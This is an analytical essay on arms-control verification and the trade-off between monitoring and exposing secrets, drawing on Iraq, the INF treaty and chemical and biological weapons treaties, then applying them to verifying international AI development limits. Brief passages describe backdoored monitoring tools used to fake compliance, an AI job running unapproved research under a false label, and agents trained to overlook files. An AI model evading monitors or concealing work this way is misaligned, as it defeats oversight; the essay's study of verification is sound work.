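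Coe and Vaynman write τ̲ for the lowest chance of detection that deters B and τ̄<sub>o</sub> for the highest level of openness at which A still prefers the agreement to an attack. If A's own intelligence is good enough (τ<sub>c</sub> ≥ τ̲), the states can agree without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspections, which can work only if τ̲ ≤ τ̄<sub>o</sub>. No agreement is possible when A's own intelligence is too weak to deter B and any inspection thorough enough to deter B would reveal so much that A would rather attack.

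In the model, if monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, the two states would always reach an agreement, however tempted B was to cheat, because B could accept closer and closer monitoring without harming itself. In a version where both states can arm and inspect, monitoring that exposes too much about either one is enough to prevent a deal.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the dispute is worth 10 in total (δ = 0.9). Without an agreement the two states fight, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2 and destroys the other 2. If B armed first, it would get 8 from a war. An attempt to arm takes 0.18 from B's payoff and succeeds one time in five.

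One attempt therefore gives B a one-in-five chance of gaining 6, which is worth about 1 after the cost. The agreement saves the 2 that a war would destroy. B could gain about 1 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so it must receive at least that much for complying. That leaves at most about 1 to persuade A not to attack. If inspections improve A's prospects in a war by more than that, A does better by attacking.

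"Exposure" in the table is this improvement in A's prospects, and B's prospects worsen by the same amount. The transparency requirement is then a 38% chance of detection if inspections expose nothing, rising to 50% when exposure reaches 1.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching an attempt | Exposure at first | Acceptable? | Exposure with a protective method | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | No, A sees too little | 0 | No, A sees too little |
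| Visits to declared sites by appointment | 30% | 0.8 | No, A sees too little | 0.3 | No, A sees too little |
| Visits to any suspected site at short notice | 60% | 1.4 | No, B exposes too much | 0.7 | Yes |
| Inspectors anywhere at any time | 90% | 2.0 | No, B exposes too much | 1.5 | No, B exposes too much |

At first no row works, and neither does a compromise halfway between the second and third rows, because at an exposure of about 1.1, B already gives away too much. The protective method, for example an instrument that shows inspectors only whether an object is banned, makes short-notice visits acceptable without changing the chances of detection.

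### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share measures how important the cases are, not how much arming the fear of exposure caused.

They argue that both conditions for failure held in Iraq. Iraq could have rebuilt its weapons quickly and had already fooled American intelligence, so Washington needed inspectors. But thorough inspections put Saddam Hussein's safety at risk. Close enough monitoring was possible in principle, and American search teams more or less achieved it after the invasion, when the regime had already fallen and monitoring could no longer endanger it.

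Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if they had not exposed secrets. This conclusion is too strong because it leaves out sanctions. In the model, A rewards B whenever doing so benefits A, but Iraq had little reason to expect any reward for complying.

The years between the world wars are a better test, because the same governments limited one kind of weapon but failed to limit others. Treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about a new one "from one source or another". Aircraft and armies were harder to judge from outside, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and conscripts could return to civilian life until a war began.

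Inspectors had checked such limits in Germany after 1919, and even the French admitted that this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, and inspections might have revealed that the promise was worthless. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

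In the conference transcripts and internal papers they read, Coe and Vaynman found little support for the alternative explanation that governments limited battleships because they were offensive weapons. Governments never settled which weapons counted as offensive, and each tended to call the ones it relied on defensive.

In the Cold War, American officials described the trade-off in almost the same terms as the model. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA wrote that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but bring a greater "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". When the two sides discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the United States asked for inspections and the Soviet Union rejected them. American officials privately decided they did not want inspectors in some of their own plants either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two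 governments signed SALT I, an agreement that needed no inspectors. It limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves, largely because silos were what the satellites could see.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles came closest to the worked example. The Soviets built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the similar-looking SS-25, which it would allow. The Americans devised a sensor that could identify any SS-20 leaving the plant without revealing the SS-25's design. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. The two sides then signed the treaty in 1987.

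Coe and Vaynman state their predictions in "if and only if" form. It would count against those predictions if rivals kept an agreement about a weapon that neither could detect, if a host accepted inspections that gravely endangered it, or if rivals continued to arm even though adequate and harmless monitoring was available.

Coe and Vaynman count something as a deal only if nobody arms under it, so their theory is about when limits hold, not when governments sign treaties. Governments signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons with no system of inspection, even though such weapons are very hard to detect from outside. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme despite the ban, so the case does not refute the theory.

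Nobody can measure exposure directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer it from what officials said. An analyst could easily call the risk mild just because an agreement succeeded. This objection applies less to the missile talks, since the inspection plan changed before the treaty did. Iraq is weaker evidence because several explanations fit the case.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later developed a theory about two properties of technologies with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and when it is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology, and when it is high, the same access reveals more unrelated secrets. Daley and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence (AI far more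 capable than people), both use this theory to judge how hard AI would be to inspect.

Daley compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may be in a factory full of valuable trade secrets. Arms control is most likely to succeed when a weapons technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and little integrated into civilian industry, and least likely when the opposite is true.

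AI in general does badly on both counts, because the same model can write advertisements and military plans, and the same chips can run in a bank and in an intelligence agency. Inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty could use a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

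*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about an agreement that covers only the development of superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites, and no economy would yet depend on a system that had not been built. Governments could also keep military AI out of the buildings where companies train the largest models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites.

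The argument about size has some support. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single study, which found that a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, can be detected. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a site that size would need more than nine months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it did not look closely at deliberate concealment, and several smaller sites might share the work.

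Finding a data centre is also easier than knowing what its chips are doing. Daley thinks the computing power used for the most advanced AI "sits uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of chips is a visible industrial plant, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they have been used. The answers would also show where a country's bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work. The hope that superintelligence projects will be distinguishable from other AI work therefore depends on companies not training superintelligent systems in the same buildings, and with the same methods, as their commercial products.

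The two papers also differ over how much a state could gain by cheating, which is W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> in the model. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that even the winner of a race would risk war and loss of control. If governments believed this, B would have less to gain from arming, and both requirements would be easier to meet. Daley assumes limited gains only for the sake of argument, and concedes that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

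Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and tell the states only whether each had complied. This would remove the problem if both states trusted the third party and nobody infiltrated it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a technical version, in which an AI auditor on protected hardware answers only true-or-false questions about the data it reads. By contrast, the technical body in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. That makes it hard for the body to hide a violation from either government, but it gives up the protection of reporting only whether each state complied.

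### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology should help in principle, because it lets A see more without entering B's buildings. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that it can also make the same inspection more useful for espionage. The outcome depends on how the technology affects outside monitoring and concealment, and on whether A can show that it controls the information it collects.

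Daley argues that with AI these effects can reinforce one another. A host worries about what an adversary's AI might infer from its records, so it hands over fewer of them. The other side is then less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which give the host more reason to worry.

Daley's point about domestic opponents comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest. Similar arguments could arise over how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect. In the model, opponents raise the lowest acceptable chance of detection, τ̲, and better analysis of the same records lowers the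 highest safe level of openness, τ̄<sub>o</sub>.

The loop is plausible but not inevitable, because better analysis also makes inspectors more likely to catch cheating with the access they already have. Satellites had this effect in the 1970s, and by then the superpowers could do without inspectors. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether anyone could achieve this against a hostile state.

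### Spying that the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman mention that inspectors may include spies, but in their equations exposure depends only on how open the host is, and both sides know how much each level of openness reveals. This fits information that inspections reveal incidentally, but not covert collection. According to the Washington Post, the antennas in UNSCOM's camera system increased Iraq's exposure, by an amount Iraq could not know, without making Iraq more open or helping UNSCOM catch it cheating.

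A host that suspects this has to guess how large the risk is, and a wrong guess will lead it to reject a safe agreement or accept a dangerous one. Making the agreed inspections less intrusive may not help much, because a hidden transmitter can work just as well in a building that inspectors visit only twice a year.

The host can cheat in a similar way. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems. It also warns that rivals who design monitoring tools together might hide backdoors in them to fake compliance. Such a backdoor would lower the chance of detection without changing the inspecting state's estimate of it.

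## How inspection agreements have tried to limit spying

One remedy for hidden transmitters is to let the host examine the inspectors' equipment before they use it. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other that right in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty also specified where inspectors could go, who could use a camera and which inspectors the host could reject.

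Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union relied on the other's good intentions. In 1988 ten Soviet inspectors arrived at a General Dynamics plant in San Diego. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* expected them to be ten of the KGB's best and promised "FBI agents hanging from the rafters." The official was guessing about the Soviet inspectors, but the American teams certainly included people with intelligence backgrounds. The two colonels who took turns commanding the American inspectors in Russia had both been military attachés in Moscow.

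### The fence at Votkinsk

The treaty let up to 30 Americans live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, for up to 13 years. They watched its gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history. Soviet staff had to declare any load big enough to be a banned SS-20, and the inspectors measured it, while smaller vehicles passed without being measured.

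These rules kept inspectors from learning much more than they needed to verify compliance, but some extra information still reached them. The treaty's inspection protocol required a monthly count of the missile loads that left the plant, so the Americans learned how quickly the Soviet Union was producing the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed, but not how the plant made it.

The host also controlled what inspectors did off duty. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse with the American team, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a full day ahead to go out, and always had an escort. Her letter appears in the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. In Utah, Soviet inspectors spoke to local clubs and went to sports events, but the American escorts did not let them visit private homes.

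Soviet inspectors were stationed in Utah for reciprocity. The United States was not assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered a plant at Magna that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Reciprocity alone does not block any route to espionage, but it gives each government a reason for restraint, because the other can retaliate in kind. The Federation of American Scientists records that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it could not retaliate in kind.

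These inspections produced no spying scandal like UNSCOM's, but that is only modest evidence that nobody spied, since successful spying stays secret. The restrictions do not seem to have made the inspections useless. Baker found no known major failure to detect cheating under the treaty's verification system.

### Equipment that the host examines first

Each time inspectors brought equipment into the country, their escorts examined it in front of them. Both sides had to be satisfied that it "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements." If anything failed, the host impounded it until the team went home. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers in a storeroom that neither side could open alone.

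During short-notice inspections, inspectors could not take their own photographs. They had to ask an escort to take them with an instant camera that made two prints, and each side kept one. An inspector and an escort both signed every measurement. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment permitted under the later START treaty on long-range weapons, down to lens tissue and spare batteries.

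These rules make spying harder, at least when it relies on equipment, but they can take a long time to apply. At Votkinsk, the Americans planned to use an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to measure a missile's second stage while the missile was still inside its canister and railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, then the equipment and the operating procedures. The scanner was not ready until early 1990, about a year and a half after the inspectors arrived.

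Even then, Soviet officials objected to the X-ray safety procedures, the joint operating rules and the storage of the magnetic tapes. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar through the scanner. The railcar stood under American guard until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away and sent out two more without scans. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. According to the official history, the changes did not reduce what the scanner could do under the agreed rules.

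Some of this may have been obstruction, but the concern about the tapes was reasonable. The Americans needed only the length and diameter of one stage, but a tape might record more details of a missile that the Soviet Union was allowed to build. In the meantime, the treaty gave the inspectors a cruder check by letting them look inside an open canister eight times a year.

Inspecting equipment does not stop a country from misusing what the equipment is allowed to record. A treaty signed in 1992 put Eisenhower's "open skies" idea into practice, and it let hosts examine the visiting aircraft and its cameras and send their own people on the flight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015) reports that Vincent Stewart, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that year he was "very concerned" about how the treaty was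 being applied. He would explain only in a closed hearing. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and one of its complaints was that Russia appeared to be using the photographs to plan attacks on infrastructure. Moscow had objected to Eisenhower's original proposal for much the same reason.

### Refusing inspectors and keeping their findings secret

Under the 1987 treaty, each side submitted lists of up to 200 names, and the other could reject people before they travelled. It could also have an inspector removed later for breaking the inspection rules, or for a past crime or expulsion. Under START, each side could still object to named inspectors.

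The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, gives hosts a similar right. If the state objects to an inspector the agency proposes, the agency must suggest someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

A host's right to reject individual inspectors works best against those it already suspects of spying. It does little to stop an agent the host hasn't identified, and a host can also use it to remove inspectors because they are good at their jobs. Iran has withdrawn its approval of several experienced European inspectors.

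Confidentiality clauses are meant to prevent leaks. The standard agreement forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with other states, except for specific information that the Board needs to oversee safeguards. If a design is especially sensitive, the host can keep the drawings on its own premises and let inspectors study them there. This protects the drawings better than a promise of confidentiality, because there is no file in Vienna for anyone to copy.

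The promise of confidentiality has not always been kept. Richter wrote to the American mission about Iraq's reactor despite his duty of confidentiality, and restricted reports on Iran have appeared on public websites. The exception for the Board matters a great deal to a host country whose enemies sit on it.

Confidentiality has a much narrower meaning between two rival states. The 1987 protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without "the express permission of the inspecting Party", which was their own government. This could keep an American inspector from talking to a newspaper, but the US government could still allow the inspector to share information with the CIA.

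### Managed access

Managed access addresses spillover by letting the host hide secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty, provided that inspectors can still check what the treaty covers. An early version appears in the rules for inspecting conventional forces in Europe, which a British statute reproduces as *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992). If the host says that an armoured vehicle only looks like a troop carrier, inspectors can have its hatches opened and look in from outside to check that it could not carry an infantry squad. The crew may cover sensitive equipment first.

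The 1987 missile treaty required the host to resolve inspectors' doubts about covered objects at some sites. The host's own staff could lift part of the cover, or measure or weigh the object, to satisfy the inspectors that it was not a banned missile. Without this duty, a host could hide a violation by covering it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, applies managed access to entire sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the convention's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The United States had proposed very open challenge inspections in 1984, but later backed away as its officials considered what foreigners might see at American sites. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites and promoted managed access as a compromise.

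The host and the inspectors negotiate how much of the site the team will see, but the host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits. Inside, the host may remove papers, cover displays and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

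The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the convention. The inspectors' analyser has a mode that reports only those substances. A company can then show that a tank contains no nerve agent without disclosing the recipe for a new pesticide. This mode is a physical example of the protective method that makes short-notice visits acceptable in Coe and Vaynman's model.

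But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a determined cheat with more than four days to prepare. Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke such inspections when a great power protects the violator. Syria fits this description. When it was accused of chemical attacks during its civil war, the convention's inspectorate used special fact-finding missions instead, and Russia defended Syria throughout.

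The United States did not fully trust these protections either. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it barred samples taken in the United States from being sent abroad for analysis. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Managed access has been used more in routine visits. Chemical companies have accepted these visits since 1997, under rules their trade associations helped negotiate.

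### Trade secrets and the biological weapons ban

American drug companies were much less willing to accept inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had none, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations. The drug companies' main trade association feared that visitors would learn how companies made their products, and that a mistaken accusation of making weapons could ruin a company's reputation.

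The companies had good reason to worry about samples. A drug maker may spend years breeding a microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and anyone who took a few cells could grow more. They would have the microbe itself, just as a thief who copied an AI model's weights would have the model. Chemical companies have secrets too, but sampling is less of a risk for them because a drop of pesticide can't be grown into more.

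The 2001 draft tried to meet these objections by letting the host decide how much visitors saw on routine visits. The United States rejected it anyway that July, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and defence work and would still fail to catch cheats. It was hard to meet both objections, because many of the changes that protected companies also made the visits less likely to find anything. In biology, the range of access that would catch cheats without exposing secrets may have been narrow or nonexistent.

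Industry's fears for its commercial secrets were probably sincere, but the government also had secrets of its own to protect. That September the New York Times revealed several secret American projects on defence against germ weapons, one of which had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. Inspectors might have come across such work, or asked why the United States had not declared it.

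### UNMOVIC, the reformed inspectorate

UNMOVIC is the nearest thing to a test of whether reform can prevent spying, because it inspected the same country as UNSCOM and looked for the same weapons. The Security Council created it in December 1999 to finish UNSCOM's work, and Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, led it.

UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, unlike the inspectors governments had lent to UNSCOM. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* (June 2003), Blix said the Council had wanted an international body and "not any kind of adjunct to western intelligence". Before inspections began, he had promised in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* to throw out anybody he found working for another agency. Being paid by the UN removes a government's most obvious hold over an inspector, but it doesn't guarantee that the inspector has no second employer.

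Like the Amorim panel, Blix wanted governments to give the inspectorate intelligence and get nothing in return. One officer would receive whatever they supplied, and only that officer and Blix would see all of it unless the supplier allowed others to. Blix acknowledged that UNMOVIC might have to tell suppliers what interested it. Such requests can reveal information, since a government asked for photographs of a warehouse learns that inspectors suspect the warehouse.

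Control of equipment also depended heavily on Blix. The United States offered UNMOVIC equipment and helped run its training courses. Resolution 1441, which the Council passed in November 2002, allowed the inspectors to import what they needed and barred Iraq from searching them or their baggage, the reverse of the rule at Votkinsk. Blix insisted that UNMOVIC's job did not include finding Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns, but Iraq could not open the inspectors' radios to check for spying devices. It had to trust UNMOVIC to notice anything a lender had hidden inside. UNSCOM had reportedly failed to notice the antennas hidden in its camera relays.

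The reforms did not persuade Iraq to let inspectors back in. Ritter wrote in June 2000 that Iraq had dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM. Iraq also objected that the new resolution offered only to suspend sanctions, not to lift them. It readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

UNMOVIC's inspections went more smoothly than UNSCOM's. UNMOVIC carried out about 700 in less than four months and, by Blix's account, Iraq never denied it access, though it had often denied access to UNSCOM. Blix partly credited the inspectors' correct behaviour, because he thought earlier inspectors had wounded Iraqi pride. But he also said that Iraq became much more cooperative once about 50,000 foreign troops had gathered nearby, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2004). The reforms coincided with the threat of war, so the improvement cannot be credited to the reforms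 alone.

Blix recalled that Iraqi officials still "accused us of being spies from time to time" and called some of the inspectors' questions illegitimate. In a January 2003 speech, Saddam Hussein said that inspectors were doing intelligence work by compiling lists of scientists and asking about army camps. He offered no proof of covert collection. Resolution 1441 entitled the inspectors to the scientists' names, so part of his complaint was about work the Security Council had authorised.

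Blix accepted that Iraq had a valid fear of spillover, in which inspectors who came across conventional weapons might pass the details to foreign intelligence agencies, which could use them to choose targets. He tried to reassure the Iraqis, but UNMOVIC had no safeguards agreement that made Iraq's information confidential, and it reported to the Security Council, where the United States and Britain had permanent seats. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003 and the war began the next day (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

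### Listening to the inspectors instead

A government that wants to know what inspectors have found can also listen to their phone calls. This falls outside the four routes because the eavesdropper needs neither a place on the team nor an informer at headquarters. Inspection agreements can do little about it.

The best-documented case from that period concerned diplomats. In March 2003 the Observer, a British newspaper, published a memo in which a US National Security Agency official asked for British help monitoring Security Council members before a vote on Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's equivalent agency, admitted leaking it. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in February 2004.

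The day after that, Clare Short, a former British minister, said she had read transcripts of Kofi Annan's conversations while she was in government. Prime Minister Tony Blair called her irresponsible but would not confirm or deny the claim. Australia's national broadcaster then reported that intelligence agencies had monitored Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq. Blix had suspected surveillance but had no proof. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for material to use against him.

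The memo is strong evidence of a request to eavesdrop on Council members. Short's account is first-hand but uncorroborated, and the stories about Blix and ElBaradei relied on unnamed sources. If those stories are right, UNMOVIC's one-way rule for intelligence had a large gap, because information could get out without anyone on Blix's staff breaking the rule.

### Who inspects, and with what

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, invited researchers to work with its data on arms control agreements. More than 20 teams took part over two days, according to the centre's *AMC Data*, so the results are quick analyses, not formal studies by the centre.

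Leklem and Maheshwari looked at who carries out 99 verification mechanisms, such as a right to visit a base or monitor a factory. So did Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*. Leklem and Maheshwari count 33 treaties and Chennery and colleagues 31 agreements. A third team, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, also used 31. The discrepancy does not seem to affect the mechanisms, because the percentages that the first two teams report work out to the same numbers:

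| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | States inspect each other | An international body inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two states | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Among several states | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 99 | 78 | 21 |

International bodies handle only about a fifth of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. Leklem and Maheshwari also found that these bodies use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. They do not give the counts behind this ratio, and the counts may be small. For example, the ratio would be in that range if 7 of the 21 mechanisms handled by international bodies used remote monitoring and 3 of the other 78 did.

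The direction of the difference makes sense. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so it cannot keep 30 people at every gate. Its cameras and electronic seals keep working after its inspectors leave. Two rival states can also rely on their own satellites. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means, which include satellites, are in bilateral agreements.

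Those two-state treaties had some of the most thorough inspections. Miars and colleagues scored agreements out of 100, using their own weights for features such as depth of access. START I got 59 and the 1987 missile treaty 54, while the biological weapons ban got 19. They attribute the high scores to Washington and Moscow being equally able to demand strict checks from each other. The last treaty in this series, New START, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes verifying a future agreement by technical means instead of visits.

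Replacing inspectors with instruments would prevent inspectors from spying in person, but in Iraq, spying devices were reportedly hidden in the remote monitoring equipment. Letting the host examine the equipment, as was done at Votkinsk, addresses that risk but gives the host a chance to tamper with it. The 1987 protocol therefore forbade the host to interfere with equipment once it was installed, and let the inspectors use devices to authenticate their data.

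## How AI could inspect AI development, and what it would see

At Votkinsk, American inspectors stayed outside the missile plant and measured what came through the gate. Inspectors would learn little by watching the gate of an AI developer, because someone could send a trained model out over a network or carry it out on a small drive. Proposals for inspecting AI development start with the developer's computers instead, and differ mainly in how much of the contents foreign inspectors could read.

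### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) makes the most open proposal, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change these files or start computing jobs. They could also walk through the data centres, examine equipment and question employees.

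According to the commentary, none of this needs new technology. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. Letting inspectors see these records might take little more than setting up user accounts for them.

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors search this mass of files for possible violations using AI agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The inspectors would then review whatever the agents flagged.

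Suppose an agreement forbids AI systems from running AI research without human approval. An agent could list the jobs that used the most compute and look up who or what had started each one. It might find that a job labelled "customer support test" had used a tenth of the chips for a week. It would then compare the label with the code that ran and with the engineers' messages from that week. If the code was improving the company's next model and no engineer had approved it, the agent would report the job to the inspectors.

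Counting chips would not reveal this violation, because every chip was where it should be. Whole-lab inspection could therefore enforce detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or which skills a company may train into a finished model. Inspectors could also check that a data centre's emergency shutdown works.

The drawback is that officials of a rival government would read company files in plain language. The commentary accepts this partly on the grounds that states will steal such secrets anyway. It does not settle whose agents should search the files. A company could train its own agents to overlook certain files, but an outside agent would read everything on behalf of a foreign government.

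### Narrower checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a developer complied. The developer would declare its large groups of chips, called clusters, and what it used them for. The inspectorate would then have to confirm four things:

1. The declared work happened as the developer described it.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
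3. The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
4. The developer has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check, so even excellent tests of declared models would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden clusters. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The scheme is less intrusive because it leaves smaller projects unchecked.

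Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would enforce its limits on training by tracking chips and checking their use.

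In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread one training run over many small data centres and that a treaty may need to cover secret AI work by intelligence agencies and armed forces. Their proposed system records a fingerprint of each computation as it happens. Both sides can later check the fingerprints against the original files in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together.

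*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check that would limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, without requiring anyone to read their data. Groups that train a model together must each regularly send and receive adjustments to all the weights, while groups that answer users' questions only need to send and receive text.

The report calculates this for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights from the American company Meta. A group of 128 chips needs to send about 131 gigabytes a second to train it in the ordinary way, but handles only about 85 kilobytes of text a second when answering users. Known methods for training over slow connections might cut the training rate ten-thousandfold, to 13 megabytes a second. The report suggests a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which leaves room for text but would slow even training with those methods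 about a hundredfold.

Inspectors would need to examine the cables and block radio signals, but they would never see a user's question or a line of code. Loading the model at the limited speed would take 75 days, so operators would sometimes need a faster connection, and inspectors would have to watch how they used it. Better techniques for working over slow connections could make the limit obsolete.

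### What each kind of data gives away

A list of equipment is probably the least revealing information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible counterparts for AI. One counterpart is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Krawec rates it as hard to introduce soon because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

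An inventory shows what a developer could do but not what it did. To learn that, inspectors would need data that also reveals more about everything else the developer does.

| Data | Violation it can reveal | Unrelated secret it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips have gone missing and may be at a hidden site | How much computing power the country has, and where an enemy could destroy it |
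| Power use | Chips worked longer or harder than the declared jobs required | When a laboratory or an intelligence agency is unusually busy |
| Workload records | The developer ran a large training job that it did not declare | Research priorities, failed experiments and how much each customer uses the service |
| Code | The developer used a banned training method | Ways to get more ability from the same chips, and security flaws |
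| Training data | The developer trained a model on banned material, such as the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses | Customers' conversations and classified documents |
| Weights | The model has forbidden abilities or is not the one declared | The model itself, which a thief could run or retrain |
| Staff messages | Employees planned to hide a violation | Business plans, government contracts and which employees are unhappy enough to recruit |

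Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than a record of their use. An enemy could choose bombing targets from the list, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is more reassuring for countries that can deter each other than for a weaker country such as Iran, which has refused to reveal where its uranium is.

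Weights are the most valuable item in the table, but inspectors do not always need a copy. Testers mostly give a model tasks and study its answers, which they can do while the developer keeps the weights. Some tests require much fuller access. For example, testers may have to retrain a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability.

Staff messages are the best evidence of intent, but they are also the hardest to filter. An engineer might discuss a banned experiment, a child's illness and a navy contract in the same conversation, and an inspector has to read all of it to find the relevant part. A power meter doesn't expose such private details because it records only electricity use.

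### Checking data without seeing it

Confidential verification is an attempt to use the more sensitive kinds of data without exposing them. A sealed computer runs a program that both sides have agreed on, using the developer's secret data as input, and releases only the verdict. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic component, a "trusted computer", which issues its result with a certificate that the result came from a specific program and input. Forging a certificate is practically impossible if the underlying cryptography is sound.

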